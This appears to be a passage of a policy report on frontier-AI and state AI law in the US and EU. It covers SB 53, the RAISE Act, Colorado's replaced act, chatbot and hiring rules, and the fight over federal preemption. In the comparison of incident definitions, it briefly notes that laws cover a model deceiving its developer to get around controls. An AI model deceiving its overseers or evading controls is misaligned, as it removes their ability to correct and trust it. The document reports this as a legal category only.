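Under SB 53, a large developer can be penalized for failing to follow its own framework. Suppose the framework promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and the developer skips the test for one release. Before 2026, it risked bad publicity and perhaps a federal case for deceiving consumers. Now it has violated state law. If it also claims publicly that it followed the framework, it may have violated a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The state attorney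 general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

An early dispute centered on the wording of a company's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high but had not applied the safeguards its framework required at that level. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying its framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. Penalizing companies for breaking their commitments therefore also gives them a reason to word those commitments loosely.

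California law prohibits a company from breaking the commitments in its framework, but the company may change the framework to withdraw them. If a change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature began with a stricter bill, passed in June 2025, that would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

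Hochul had objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as meeting her concerns by aligning the law with California's. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York also adopted California's two classes of developer. The original bill had set a threshold based partly on training costs of $100 million.

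From 1 January 2027, New York will require large frontier developers to publish frameworks and adhere to them, according to Davis Polk. They must also file disclosures with the state. New York's rules differ from California's mainly in how quickly developers must report incidents and in who supervises them. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident after identifying it, and a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will oversee them. The department can also write further rules.

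Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* adds that the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report or makes false statements, but private citizens cannot sue under the Act. It gives maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it predates the final amendments. The firm's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation under the amended law.

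### Where the three regimes agree and differ

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations; no revenue test | 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| Framework | Under the code, send it to the AI Office; publish a summary only if needed | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
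| Outside review | The code requires it, with exceptions | Optional, but large developers must disclose its extent | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation (an earlier account gives $3 million for repeats) |
| Penalties available from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

In all three places, a leading developer is expected to write down how it manages severe risks, do what it has written, and report serious incidents. The California and New York laws can also be used to punish a company for dishonesty in what it tells the public, while Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a company that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

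Some of the differences are easy to manage. A developer that reports a fatal accident to New York within 72 hours can send much the same report to California and Brussels, and will meet all but the shortest deadlines. The work is duplicated, but nothing in the three texts obviously forces a company to break one law to obey another.

The definitions of an incident matter more than the deadlines, because the same event can require an urgent report in the EU and none in California. California counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The intrusion at Hugging Face may therefore not have qualified under California's definitions. The European code covers serious cybersecurity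 breaches whether or not anyone is hurt, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act.

The training thresholds differ by a factor of ten. A cluster performing 10²⁰ operations a second would reach the American one in 11.6 days, as calculated earlier for Biden's order. It would reach the European one in

10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁵ seconds,

or about 28 hours. Europe therefore covers many more models, including those of companies with little revenue.

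The gap in penalties is wider still. A developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could face a European fine of up to

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million,

which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. Prosecutors might count several violations, but they would need hundreds to come close.

The American laws, however, give the public more information. A signatory to the European code sends its framework and model reports to the AI Office and publishes summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, whereas California requires publication. European officials may therefore know far more about a model than Californian officials do, while European journalists learn about it from documents that American law requires.

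Convergence on this subject is strong evidence that pledges need not fragment the law, but much weaker evidence that they made regulation more orderly overall. A company still answers to three authorities, two of them in the United States, where one federal statute could have taken the place of two state laws. The rules also converge only on severe risks from a handful of developers.

### Is this the Brussels effect?

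The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world. It can work through governments that copy European law and through companies, which may find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to make a different product for each market.

European rules explain little of California's law. Its 10²⁶ threshold matches Biden's 2023 executive order, not the AI Act, and it leaves out the European code's requirement for outside evaluators. California was also drafting its bill while European experts were still finishing the code. New York then copied California. More likely, the European and American rules both drew on the frameworks that developers had been publishing since 2023, which governments on both sides of the Atlantic had endorsed in Seoul.

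The first route is more plausible, though this depends on the duty. Training and testing a model are expensive, and the same model usually serves every market. A developer that brings in an outside evaluator to comply with EU law has also tested the model that people use in Texas. Similarly, a website left out of the training data to comply with EU law is left out for users elsewhere. It is much easier to write separate documents for different jurisdictions. In December 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

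Companies can also avoid European rules by withholding a product. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, does not grant people or companies based in the EU rights in the image-reading versions. This is consistent with Bradford's theory, under which the Brussels effect should be weak wherever a company can separate one market from the others.

Public evidence is still too limited to tell whether leading developers apply the European code worldwide. The best test would be to compare the reports they send to the AI Office with how they handle models they do not offer in Europe, but those reports are mostly confidential.

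### Who sets the legal minimum

Legislators who copy company practice save time and get rules that companies can evidently follow. But they may require only what companies were already willing to do.

The laws let each company make the most important choice, which is the level of danger at which it must act. The five developers compared earlier had five different thresholds for biological weapons, and all five would probably comply with SB 53 if each developer explained its approach and followed it. In February 2026, seven weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic was able to drop its general promise to pause because the law had never required one. A company that keeps separate legal and voluntary documents may also find it easier to put its most demanding promises only in the voluntary one, which it has no statutory duty to follow. California's ban on misleading statements limits this tactic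 somewhat, because it also covers what a company says about catastrophic risk outside its framework.

Still, the new laws go beyond the pledges. They set deadlines for reporting incidents and penalties for lying, which neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments did, and few companies had accepted anything like the European rules on independent evaluators. The laws also cover companies that had not kept their pledges. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework by December 2025. It has signed the European code in full, so for any model with systemic risk it must now give the AI Office a framework or other convincing proof that it complies with the Act.

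New York most clearly shows the risk of one state copying another's law. Its legislature had passed a limit on what companies could release, which went further than California's law, but replaced it with a text that mostly requires companies to disclose and follow limits they set themselves. Lobbying may have contributed, but the retreat was also easier to defend because the bill looked unusual next to California's law. The Department of Financial Services could use its rulemaking power to demand more of developers again, though each additional demand would take New York's rules further from California's.

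## 2024 to 2026: differing AI rules across US states and sectors

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to the few companies that train the most powerful models. Far more companies use AI to choose job applicants, set insurance prices or talk to customers, and the rules for these uses vary much more. Legislatures, privacy agencies, city councils and medical regulators write these rules, mostly without reference to one another.

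### Counting the laws

By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted a total of 109 AI laws, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* by Brennen (2026), who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy. States had enacted 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 by the end of that year. Many more bills fail. In *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, counts more than 1,500 bills introduced in 45 states.

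Politicians often quote the number of state AI bills, but the total for a single year varies greatly depending on what the count includes. In March 2026, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 bills as a sign of "fifty states going in fifty different directions".

| Count for 2025 | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState: anything related to AI | 1,208 | 144 |
| New York University: AI laws, without data centres | Not given | 159 |
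| National Conference of State Legislatures: private-sector bills | 589 | Not given |
| Future of Privacy Forum: bills that could affect private developers and users | 210 | 20 |
| MultiState: mandates on private developers or users (November count) | Not given | 26 |

The first row comes from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, the third from IAPP (2026) and the fourth from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*. That last report counts some bills that had passed but were still awaiting a signature.

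MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) shows why the numbers shrink so much. The firm had found 136 new laws by November 2025. Of these, 65 dealt with deepfakes, mostly by punishing the people who make or spread them. Another 19 applied only to government, and 26 contained no mandates, such as a Mississippi law on an AI task force. That left 26 laws with duties for private companies, and 21 of those were narrow. One stops Nevada's utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency. Even the count of 26 is slightly high, since one of the laws only postponed the expiry of an existing Utah act. The number of bills introduced is also inflated, because New York and several other states often need two matching bills to make one law.

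*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, uses similar figures to dispute that there is a patchwork. Hayden examined 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33, in 12 states, regulated developers or users specifically. He concludes that states share the same concerns. They largely do, but legislators who share a concern can still write quite different duties for companies to comply with.

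Counts of state bills also omit rules made by agencies and cities. California's rules on automated decisions are agency regulations, and New York City's law on hiring software came from its city council. Each affects more employers than most of the statutes included in those counts.

### Colorado's law, replaced before it began

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. It required companies that built or used "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems were those that influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Companies that used these systems also had to write impact assessments, and developers had to publish the risks of their products.

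Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with misgivings, asking legislators to rework it and writing that he would prefer a federal framework (Hayden). The law was due to start in February 2026, but in a 2025 special session legislators could agree only to move the date to 30 June. The developer xAI then sued. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), and the state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the old law that summer (Lowenstein Sandler). Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

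Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the duty of care. It covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, as a software-generated score might when a landlord chooses a tenant.

1. Before using the score, the landlord must tell applicants about the software. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. If the landlord rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it in plain language.
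3. The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong personal data, and can ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The landlord must offer that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

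The act also treats sectors differently. Insurers subject to Colorado's own law on insurance algorithms count as compliant. A hospital is mostly exempt when it uses AI to treat patients but not to hire nurses. A bank can rely on the notice that federal credit law already requires if that notice also contains the information Colorado requires. These provisions spare companies some duplication, but they also give people different rights depending on who rejected them.

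Colorado's new AI law is due to start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The attorney general's office published draft rules on 6 October. In Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules. The office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Consumer groups including EPIC wanted stronger rules.

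The sponsors of Colorado's 2024 act were worried about bias in software that had long been in use, and Congress had done nothing about it. They were not responding to a broken promise or a single scandal. The original law never took effect, so Colorado's experience is a poor example of a state experiment. Other legislatures learned how hard such a law is to pass and keep, but nobody learned whether a duty of care reduces discrimination. Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of broad laws of this kind in 2026. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) reports for the Associated Press that legislators are returning with more targeted bills after governors vetoed or derailed the broad ones.

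### California and Texas

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. Both cover jobs, housing, lending, education and health care, and Colorado's also cover insurance and essential government services.

California's and Colorado's rules differ mainly in how large a role software must play in a decision before they apply. In California, it must "substantially replace" human decision-making. Suppose a tool scores 500 job applicants, and a recruiter who understands the scores reads each one alongside the application and has the authority to overrule it. California's rules would not apply, because a person is properly involved, but Colorado's would if the scores affected who got an interview.

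California's rules are more demanding once they apply. The business must give notice no later than when it collects the data, explain how the software works, and offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can change the result. There is an exception for some hiring tools that only assess a candidate's ability and do not unlawfully discriminate.

These rules began with a 2020 ballot initiative that required a new privacy agency to regulate automated decisions. The White House commitments came three years later, so the rules cannot have begun as a response to any failure of those commitments. The long absence of a federal privacy law is a better explanation.

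The first version of Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act resembled Colorado's 2024 law, but legislators removed most of the duties on private companies before passing it in 2025. The final act, in force since January 2026, forbids using AI to encourage self-harm or crime, to infringe constitutional rights, or to discriminate unlawfully. MultiState points out that a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough to show an intent to discriminate. A company that buys biased software without meaning to discriminate would therefore probably not break this act, though it could still break federal employment law. Texas and Colorado chose nearly opposite rules in the same absence of federal legislation, so federal inaction can explain why states legislated but not why their laws differ.

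### Companion chatbots

Visible harm explains the chatbot laws much better. Sewell Setzer III, 14, killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot, and Adam Raine, 16, killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their parents sued the companies that made the chatbots, and the cases became well known to legislators in both parties.

California and New York passed the first laws on companion chatbots in 2025. Both require operators to tell users that they are not talking to a person and to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide. California also requires operators to prevent sexual content for minors and remind them every three hours to take a break. New York requires operators to remind all users, including adults, every three hours that the chatbot is not human.

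Fourteen more states followed with laws in the first half of 2026, six controlled by Democrats and eight by Republicans. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape", while Brennen finds that most of the new laws build on the first two. Each description fits different provisions. An operator can meet the reminder requirements by showing reminders to every user, which costs little. Age checks are harder because Republican bills more often require strong verification and parental oversight. Applying the strictest version nationwide would mean collecting proof of age from adults in states that don't require it.

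OpenAI's 2023 pledge to the White House played only a small part. It included a promise to protect children, but the wording was too general to show what would count as a violation, and Character.AI had not signed it. The chatbot laws supply some of the missing detail.

### Election deepfakes

In February 2024, twenty companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and X, signed an accord in Munich in which they agreed to work on detecting and labelling deceptive AI content in that year's elections. A month earlier, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice had told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary.

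States continued to legislate after the accord. Texas and California had passed their first laws on the subject in 2019, and more than half the states now have one. Some states ban deceptive images of candidates shortly before a vote, while others only require a label. Because a fake video can spread across state lines in minutes, these differences are harder to manage than those in hiring law.

Court rulings have added to the differences among state AI rules. California passed two laws on deceptive election content in September 2024, after Elon Musk shared a parody video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. One required large platforms to block or label such content, and the other let people sue those who distributed it. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down both, holding that the first conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their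 users post, and that the second violated the First Amendment's protection of speech.

California's platforms therefore again decide for themselves, under an accord written for 2024. A state law in this field can fail on constitutional grounds that would also defeat a similar federal law, so the differences among state laws partly reflect legislators testing what the Constitution allows.

### Medicine: federal review and state pilots

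The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software according to its purpose. A company generally needs the agency's permission to sell software for diagnosing or treating disease. For most AI devices, companies get this permission by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They can also submit a plan for later updates, then make those updates without seeking permission each time. The permission applies nationwide. Congress has excluded some software that advises doctors from this regulation, if the doctors can check the basis for its advice.

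States decide who may practise medicine, and Utah has used that power to let software do some of a doctor's work. Its AI Policy Act of 2024 allows the state to relax its rules for a company's trial. Under one agreement, a system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. A second pilot, with Nolla Health, began on 5 October 2026 and lets AI issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

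The FDA asks for evidence before a product reaches patients, whereas Utah gathers much of its evidence while patients are using the product. Utah's approach is faster and may reveal problems that a laboratory test would miss, but the early patients bear more of the risk, which is presumably why the pilots began with renewals and acne. Utah also cannot decide whether such software is a medical device under federal law.

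Other states have instead tightened their rules on AI in health care. Illinois forbids licensed therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, and Nevada bars AI from practising mental health care. Texas requires practitioners to check AI-generated information before it enters a patient's record. Several states bar health insurers from refusing treatment based on an algorithm alone, and at least six passed new limits on insurers' use of AI in early 2026. Utah's pilots are meant to attract companies and make care cheaper, rather than to respond to a failed pledge or a harm.

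### Hiring: guidance that vanished and laws that stayed

In hiring, the federal government relied on guidance. In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission explained how the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to selection software. The commission said an employer could be responsible for a tool that disadvantaged a protected group, even if another company had built it. It removed the document from its website in January 2025, soon after President Trump took office. In April he told agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact. The statute had not changed, and rejected applicants could still sue, but employers had lost the clearest account of what it required.

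State and city laws did not depend on the president. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses certain hiring tools. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, so the ratio for women is

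30 ÷ 40 = 0.75.

Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the consequences of a 0.75 differ across state and city laws. New York City's law requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. Illinois forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, so a 0.75 would be evidence of a violation there. Under Texas's AI act, it would not be enough by itself to establish a violation. Colorado's new act does not require anyone to calculate the ratio.

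The city's law has had little visible effect. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Nobody can tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that outweigh or override other factors, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do.

The 2023 White House pledges promised research on bias, but they came from AI developers rather than the employers and specialist vendors that run hiring software, so they were unlikely to satisfy people worried about unfair rejections. This weakens the claim that pledges fragment regulation, because hiring rules differ greatly even though the pledges offered little in that field. The pledges might still have contributed indirectly by making a general federal AI law seem less urgent, but New York City passed its hiring software law in 2021,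 before any such pledges existed.

### One hiring tool in four places

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants to employers in Colorado, Illinois, New York City and the European Union. The table shows the company's position once all four sets of rules apply. Illinois's rules took effect in January 2026, and the EU's rules for high-risk systems are due to take effect in December 2027.

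| Duty | Colorado | Illinois | New York City | EU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid unlawful discrimination | Yes | Yes, with AI named in the law | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Tell applicants about the tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Give notice by a fixed time | Before use | Left to state rules | 10 business days before use | No fixed period | Divergent |
| Give employers instructions and known limits | Yes | No | No | Yes | Duplicated in Colorado and the EU |
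| Get an independent bias audit | No | No | Every year | No; the seller normally assesses itself | Absent outside New York City |
| Explain a rejection | Within 30 days | No | No | On request | Divergent; absent in two places |
| Provide human review | On request, if commercially reasonable | No | No | Oversight built into the system | Divergent; absent in two places |
| Assess and register the tool before sale | No | No | No | Yes | Absent outside the EU |

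None of these duties strictly conflict, though those concerning data on race come closest. New York City's audit compares applicants by race and sex, while EU law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. The seller can avoid the problem by auditing the tool with American data. The AI Act also lets companies, under strict conditions, use sensitive data to detect bias.

Federal law also limits how an employer can respond to a ratio of 0.75. In 1991, Congress banned adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, so the employer cannot add points to the scores of the group that did worse. It has to change the tool or stop using it.

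Most of the remaining work comes from differences between the rules. The seller could give every applicant ten business days' notice and explain every rejection within 30 days. But it would probably not pay for a yearly audit in places that don't require one, so applicants in Denver or Chicago would get less protection from the same software.

The table also does not show who is responsible for each duty. The employer must notify applicants and explain rejections, though its lawyers will expect the seller to supply the wording. Epstein Becker Green (2026) warns that businesses remain responsible under most state laws when they use another company's tool, and that vendor contracts often leave gaps. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that Colorado's new act voids contract clauses in which one party agrees to cover liability for the other's discrimination. If the tool also analyses recorded interviews,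 a separate 2019 Illinois law requires employers there to get the applicant's consent.

### What compliance costs, and who pays

Industry groups argue that these differences are expensive, but they rarely say how expensive. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a press release from a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, warns that inconsistent state laws can raise compliance costs but gives no figure. Crenshaw fairly complains that Colorado has not published a figure either. The only sum in Colorado's act is $46,190 for the state's law department, enough for an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, so enforcement may be limited at first.

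Two governments have produced estimates. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Together that is

€9,000 to €14,500, or about 5% to 9% of the system's value.

The Commission, which was trying to get the law passed, paid for the study behind these figures. The study estimated how long each task would take and multiplied the time by wages. This method is transparent but depends heavily on guesses about how much of the work a careful company would do anyway.

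California's privacy agency commissioned the other estimate, which initially put the first-year cost to businesses at about $3.5 billion, then at roughly $1.2 billion after the agency narrowed the rules. The estimate covers cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments as well as automated decisions, so it overstates the cost of the AI rules alone. The large drop suggests that the scope of rules can affect costs more than the number of rules.

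Neither estimate measures the cost of fragmentation. To measure it, a researcher would have to compare the cost of complying with several different laws to the cost of complying with one national law that offers similar protection, and none of these sources does so. The protection has to be similar because a strict national law could cost more than a patchwork of weak ones.

Compliance probably costs smaller sellers a larger share of their revenue, because much of the work is the same however many customers they have. As a hypothetical example, if each of four jurisdictions costs a seller $15,000 a year, the $60,000 total is 6% of revenue for a company that earns $1 million and 0.06% for one that earns $100 million. Engine makes this case for startups, arguing that inconsistency between states burdens them more than any one law does.

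That argument does not apply to every small business. A restaurant with one branch in Denver has to follow only Colorado's rules, however many other states legislate. Some small businesses are also exempt. California's rules cover only businesses with about $28 million in revenue, data on at least 100,000 people or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado's 2024 act excused many employers with fewer than 50 staff from its heaviest duties. The 2026 version has lighter duties but no exemption by size, and it also applies to non-profits. The law may therefore have become slightly more demanding for the smallest employers, although business groups fought to narrow it.

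### The NIST framework as a legal defence

A voluntary standard can reduce these differences if several states accept it as proof of care. The obvious candidate is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST, the federal standards institute, published in January 2023. Its four functions are to assign responsibility for AI risks (govern), work out where a system could do harm (map), test for those harms (measure) and decide what to do about them (manage). There is a precedent in cybersecurity. Since 2018, Ohio has offered companies that follow recognised standards, including NIST's, a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches.

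Colorado's 2024 act applied the idea to AI. A company that found and fixed a violation through testing, feedback or an internal review could defend itself by showing that it otherwise followed the NIST framework or an equivalent. If ten states had copied this, a company could have run one programme and shown the same records to ten attorneys general, even if the states' laws otherwise differed.

The replacement contains no such defence, and complying with the act does not excuse a company from any other law. Companies instead get 60 days to fix a violation, which gives them some protection but no reason to adopt a common standard.

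Texas's AI act still lets a company escape liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. This defence is worth less than it would have been under Colorado's original law, which could have punished carelessness, because a good risk programme is evidence of care. Texas mainly punishes intent, so a company that never meant to discriminate already has a good defence. California's SB 53 gives standards an even smaller role, requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate them.

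Even a widely adopted defence would standardise procedures more than results. The NIST framework includes measuring bias but does not set an acceptable impact ratio, much as Responsible Care committed chemical firms to reducing waste without specifying how much. A company could follow the framework and still sell a tool with an impact ratio of 0.75. NIST does not certify compliance, so each state's courts would decide separately what "substantially complies" means.

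The federal government can change the standard too. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. Texas's defence refers to the most recent version of NIST's guidance, so a federal revision could change what protects companies there without a vote by the state legislature.

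## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over federal preemption

Companies that object to the differences between state AI laws can ask Congress for a federal law that displaces those laws. Congress has debated several versions since May 2025 but had passed none by early December 2026. President Trump has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress, with limited success.

### Floor, ceiling and moratorium

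Preemption can take several forms. A federal floor sets minimum requirements and lets states demand more, while a federal ceiling stops states from demanding more than federal law does. A moratorium bars states from enforcing their own rules for some years, whether or not Congress has replaced them.

States differ on whether and how quickly developers must report serious incidents involving frontier models. California gives developers 15 days, or less if lives are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York will give large developers 72 hours. Most states have no such duty. If Congress set a national deadline of 15 days and preempted state rules, developers would have to report incidents in states that now require no reports, but large developers in New York would have longer to do so.

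| | New York | California | A state with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 72 hours | 15 days | No duty |
| Federal floor | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Federal ceiling, with a federal duty | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Moratorium, with no federal duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |

A federal floor would cover states that have no incident-reporting rule, but New York's deadline would still differ, and a developer might have to report the same incident to both federal and state officials. A federal ceiling would set a single deadline, but New York would lose its faster reports. A moratorium would also make the states uniform, but only by leaving all of them without a rule.

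When federal law sets only a floor, it can be hard to tell whether the federal or the state rule is stronger. A bill that two House members drafted in June 2026 had a longer deadline than New York's. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the bill's definition of an incident was broader in one respect, because it did not require actual harm and the state laws do. The definition was narrower in another, because it left out models that deceive their developers, which the state laws cover. A court would have to decide whether to compare the two rules as a whole or clause by clause.

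### The legal means and their limits

The Constitution, federal statutes and treaties are the supreme law of the country. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, so it cannot by itself cancel a state statute. A voluntary agreement between the president and some companies, such as the September 2026 accord, cannot do so either, because it does not bind states. Either can lead to a lawsuit or a bill, but state AI laws remain enforceable until a court or Congress acts, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains.

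Congress has the most direct power to preempt state law. It can specify which state laws a statute displaces, and courts will also set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one. But in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not simply order states not to legislate. A valid preemption clause must regulate private parties, for example by giving companies a right to be free of certain state rules.

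Congress can also attach conditions to federal money. In 1987 the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of some highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. Such conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the grant, and in 2012 the Court ruled that threatening states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding was coercion. An agency can add conditions only to the extent that Congress allows. A state can keep its AI law by turning down the money.

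The federal government or a company can instead sue, arguing that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. Two Supreme Court cases about California pork laws suggest that a challenge is stronger when Congress has already legislated. In 2012 the Court struck down a ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because a federal meat inspection statute barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. In 2023 it rejected a challenge to a ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The challengers in that case had no federal statute to rely on and could argue only that California was burdening interstate commerce. Opponents of state AI laws mostly lack a federal statute to rely on as well.

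Federal agencies can displace state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given them. A policy statement has less force because it only announces how an agency interprets the law, and courts may interpret the law differently.

### The moratorium votes

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of Trump's budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but exempted laws that made AI easier to use. It imposed no federal safety duties on developers. Senators discussed cutting the period to five years, but the compromise failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

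The margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it once it had no chance of passing. But the opposition was still broad. State attorneys general objected, and more than 260 state legislators called the measure "reckless", according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

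In November, House majority leader Steve Scalise tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump supported it. Democratic senator Brian Schatz called it a "poison pill", and a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) urged congressional leaders to reject it. Republicans then removed the ban from the bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that they also faced pressure from their own party.

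### Arguments for and against

Supporters of preemption first cite the cost of complying with different state laws. In the executive order he signed in December 2025, Trump argued that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". Different rules do create extra work, but nobody has measured what it costs. Trump also argued in the order that some state laws introduce ideological bias into models.

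The interstate commerce argument is stronger, at least for frontier models, because a California rule on training also affects people in Ohio who had no vote on it. It is much weaker for a Colorado law on how a Denver landlord chooses tenants.

Trump also argued that China would "easily catch us" without a single federal standard. That could happen only if state laws slowed American developers appreciably. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and METR found that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the preceding period. Nobody can say how fast Anthropic would have progressed without the law, but there is little sign that the law seriously slowed it. A state law that limited training could slow developers much more than one that requires disclosure.

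In 2025, opponents mainly objected that Congress was offering nothing to replace the state laws. State officials told StateScoop that they were legislating on deepfake scams, algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs because Congress had not. Companies that face many state laws have a reason to ask for a federal one, and a moratorium would remove that reason. This weakens any argument that a moratorium would help by giving Congress time to write a national law. Congress has also had more than 25 years to pass a general privacy law and has not done so.

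Neither Trump's public appeal that November nor the order cited companies' voluntary commitments as a reason for states not to regulate AI. This counts against the claim that such commitments forestalled regulation in this case. But if the moratorium had passed, those commitments would have been most of what governed frontier developers' safety work in the United States.

### What Executive Order 14365 produced

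After an attempt to include preemption in the defence bill failed, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses a range of executive powers and also calls for a federal statute.

| Step | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | The attorney general created it on 9 January |
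| A Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March | Still missing on 24 April |
| A notice limiting broadband money for states on that list | 11 March | Apparently also late |
| A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on which state laws its own statute displaces | 11 March | The agency proposed one on 1 July |
| A Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Could not fall due without the list |
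| A proposal for legislation | No date | The White House published one on 20 March |

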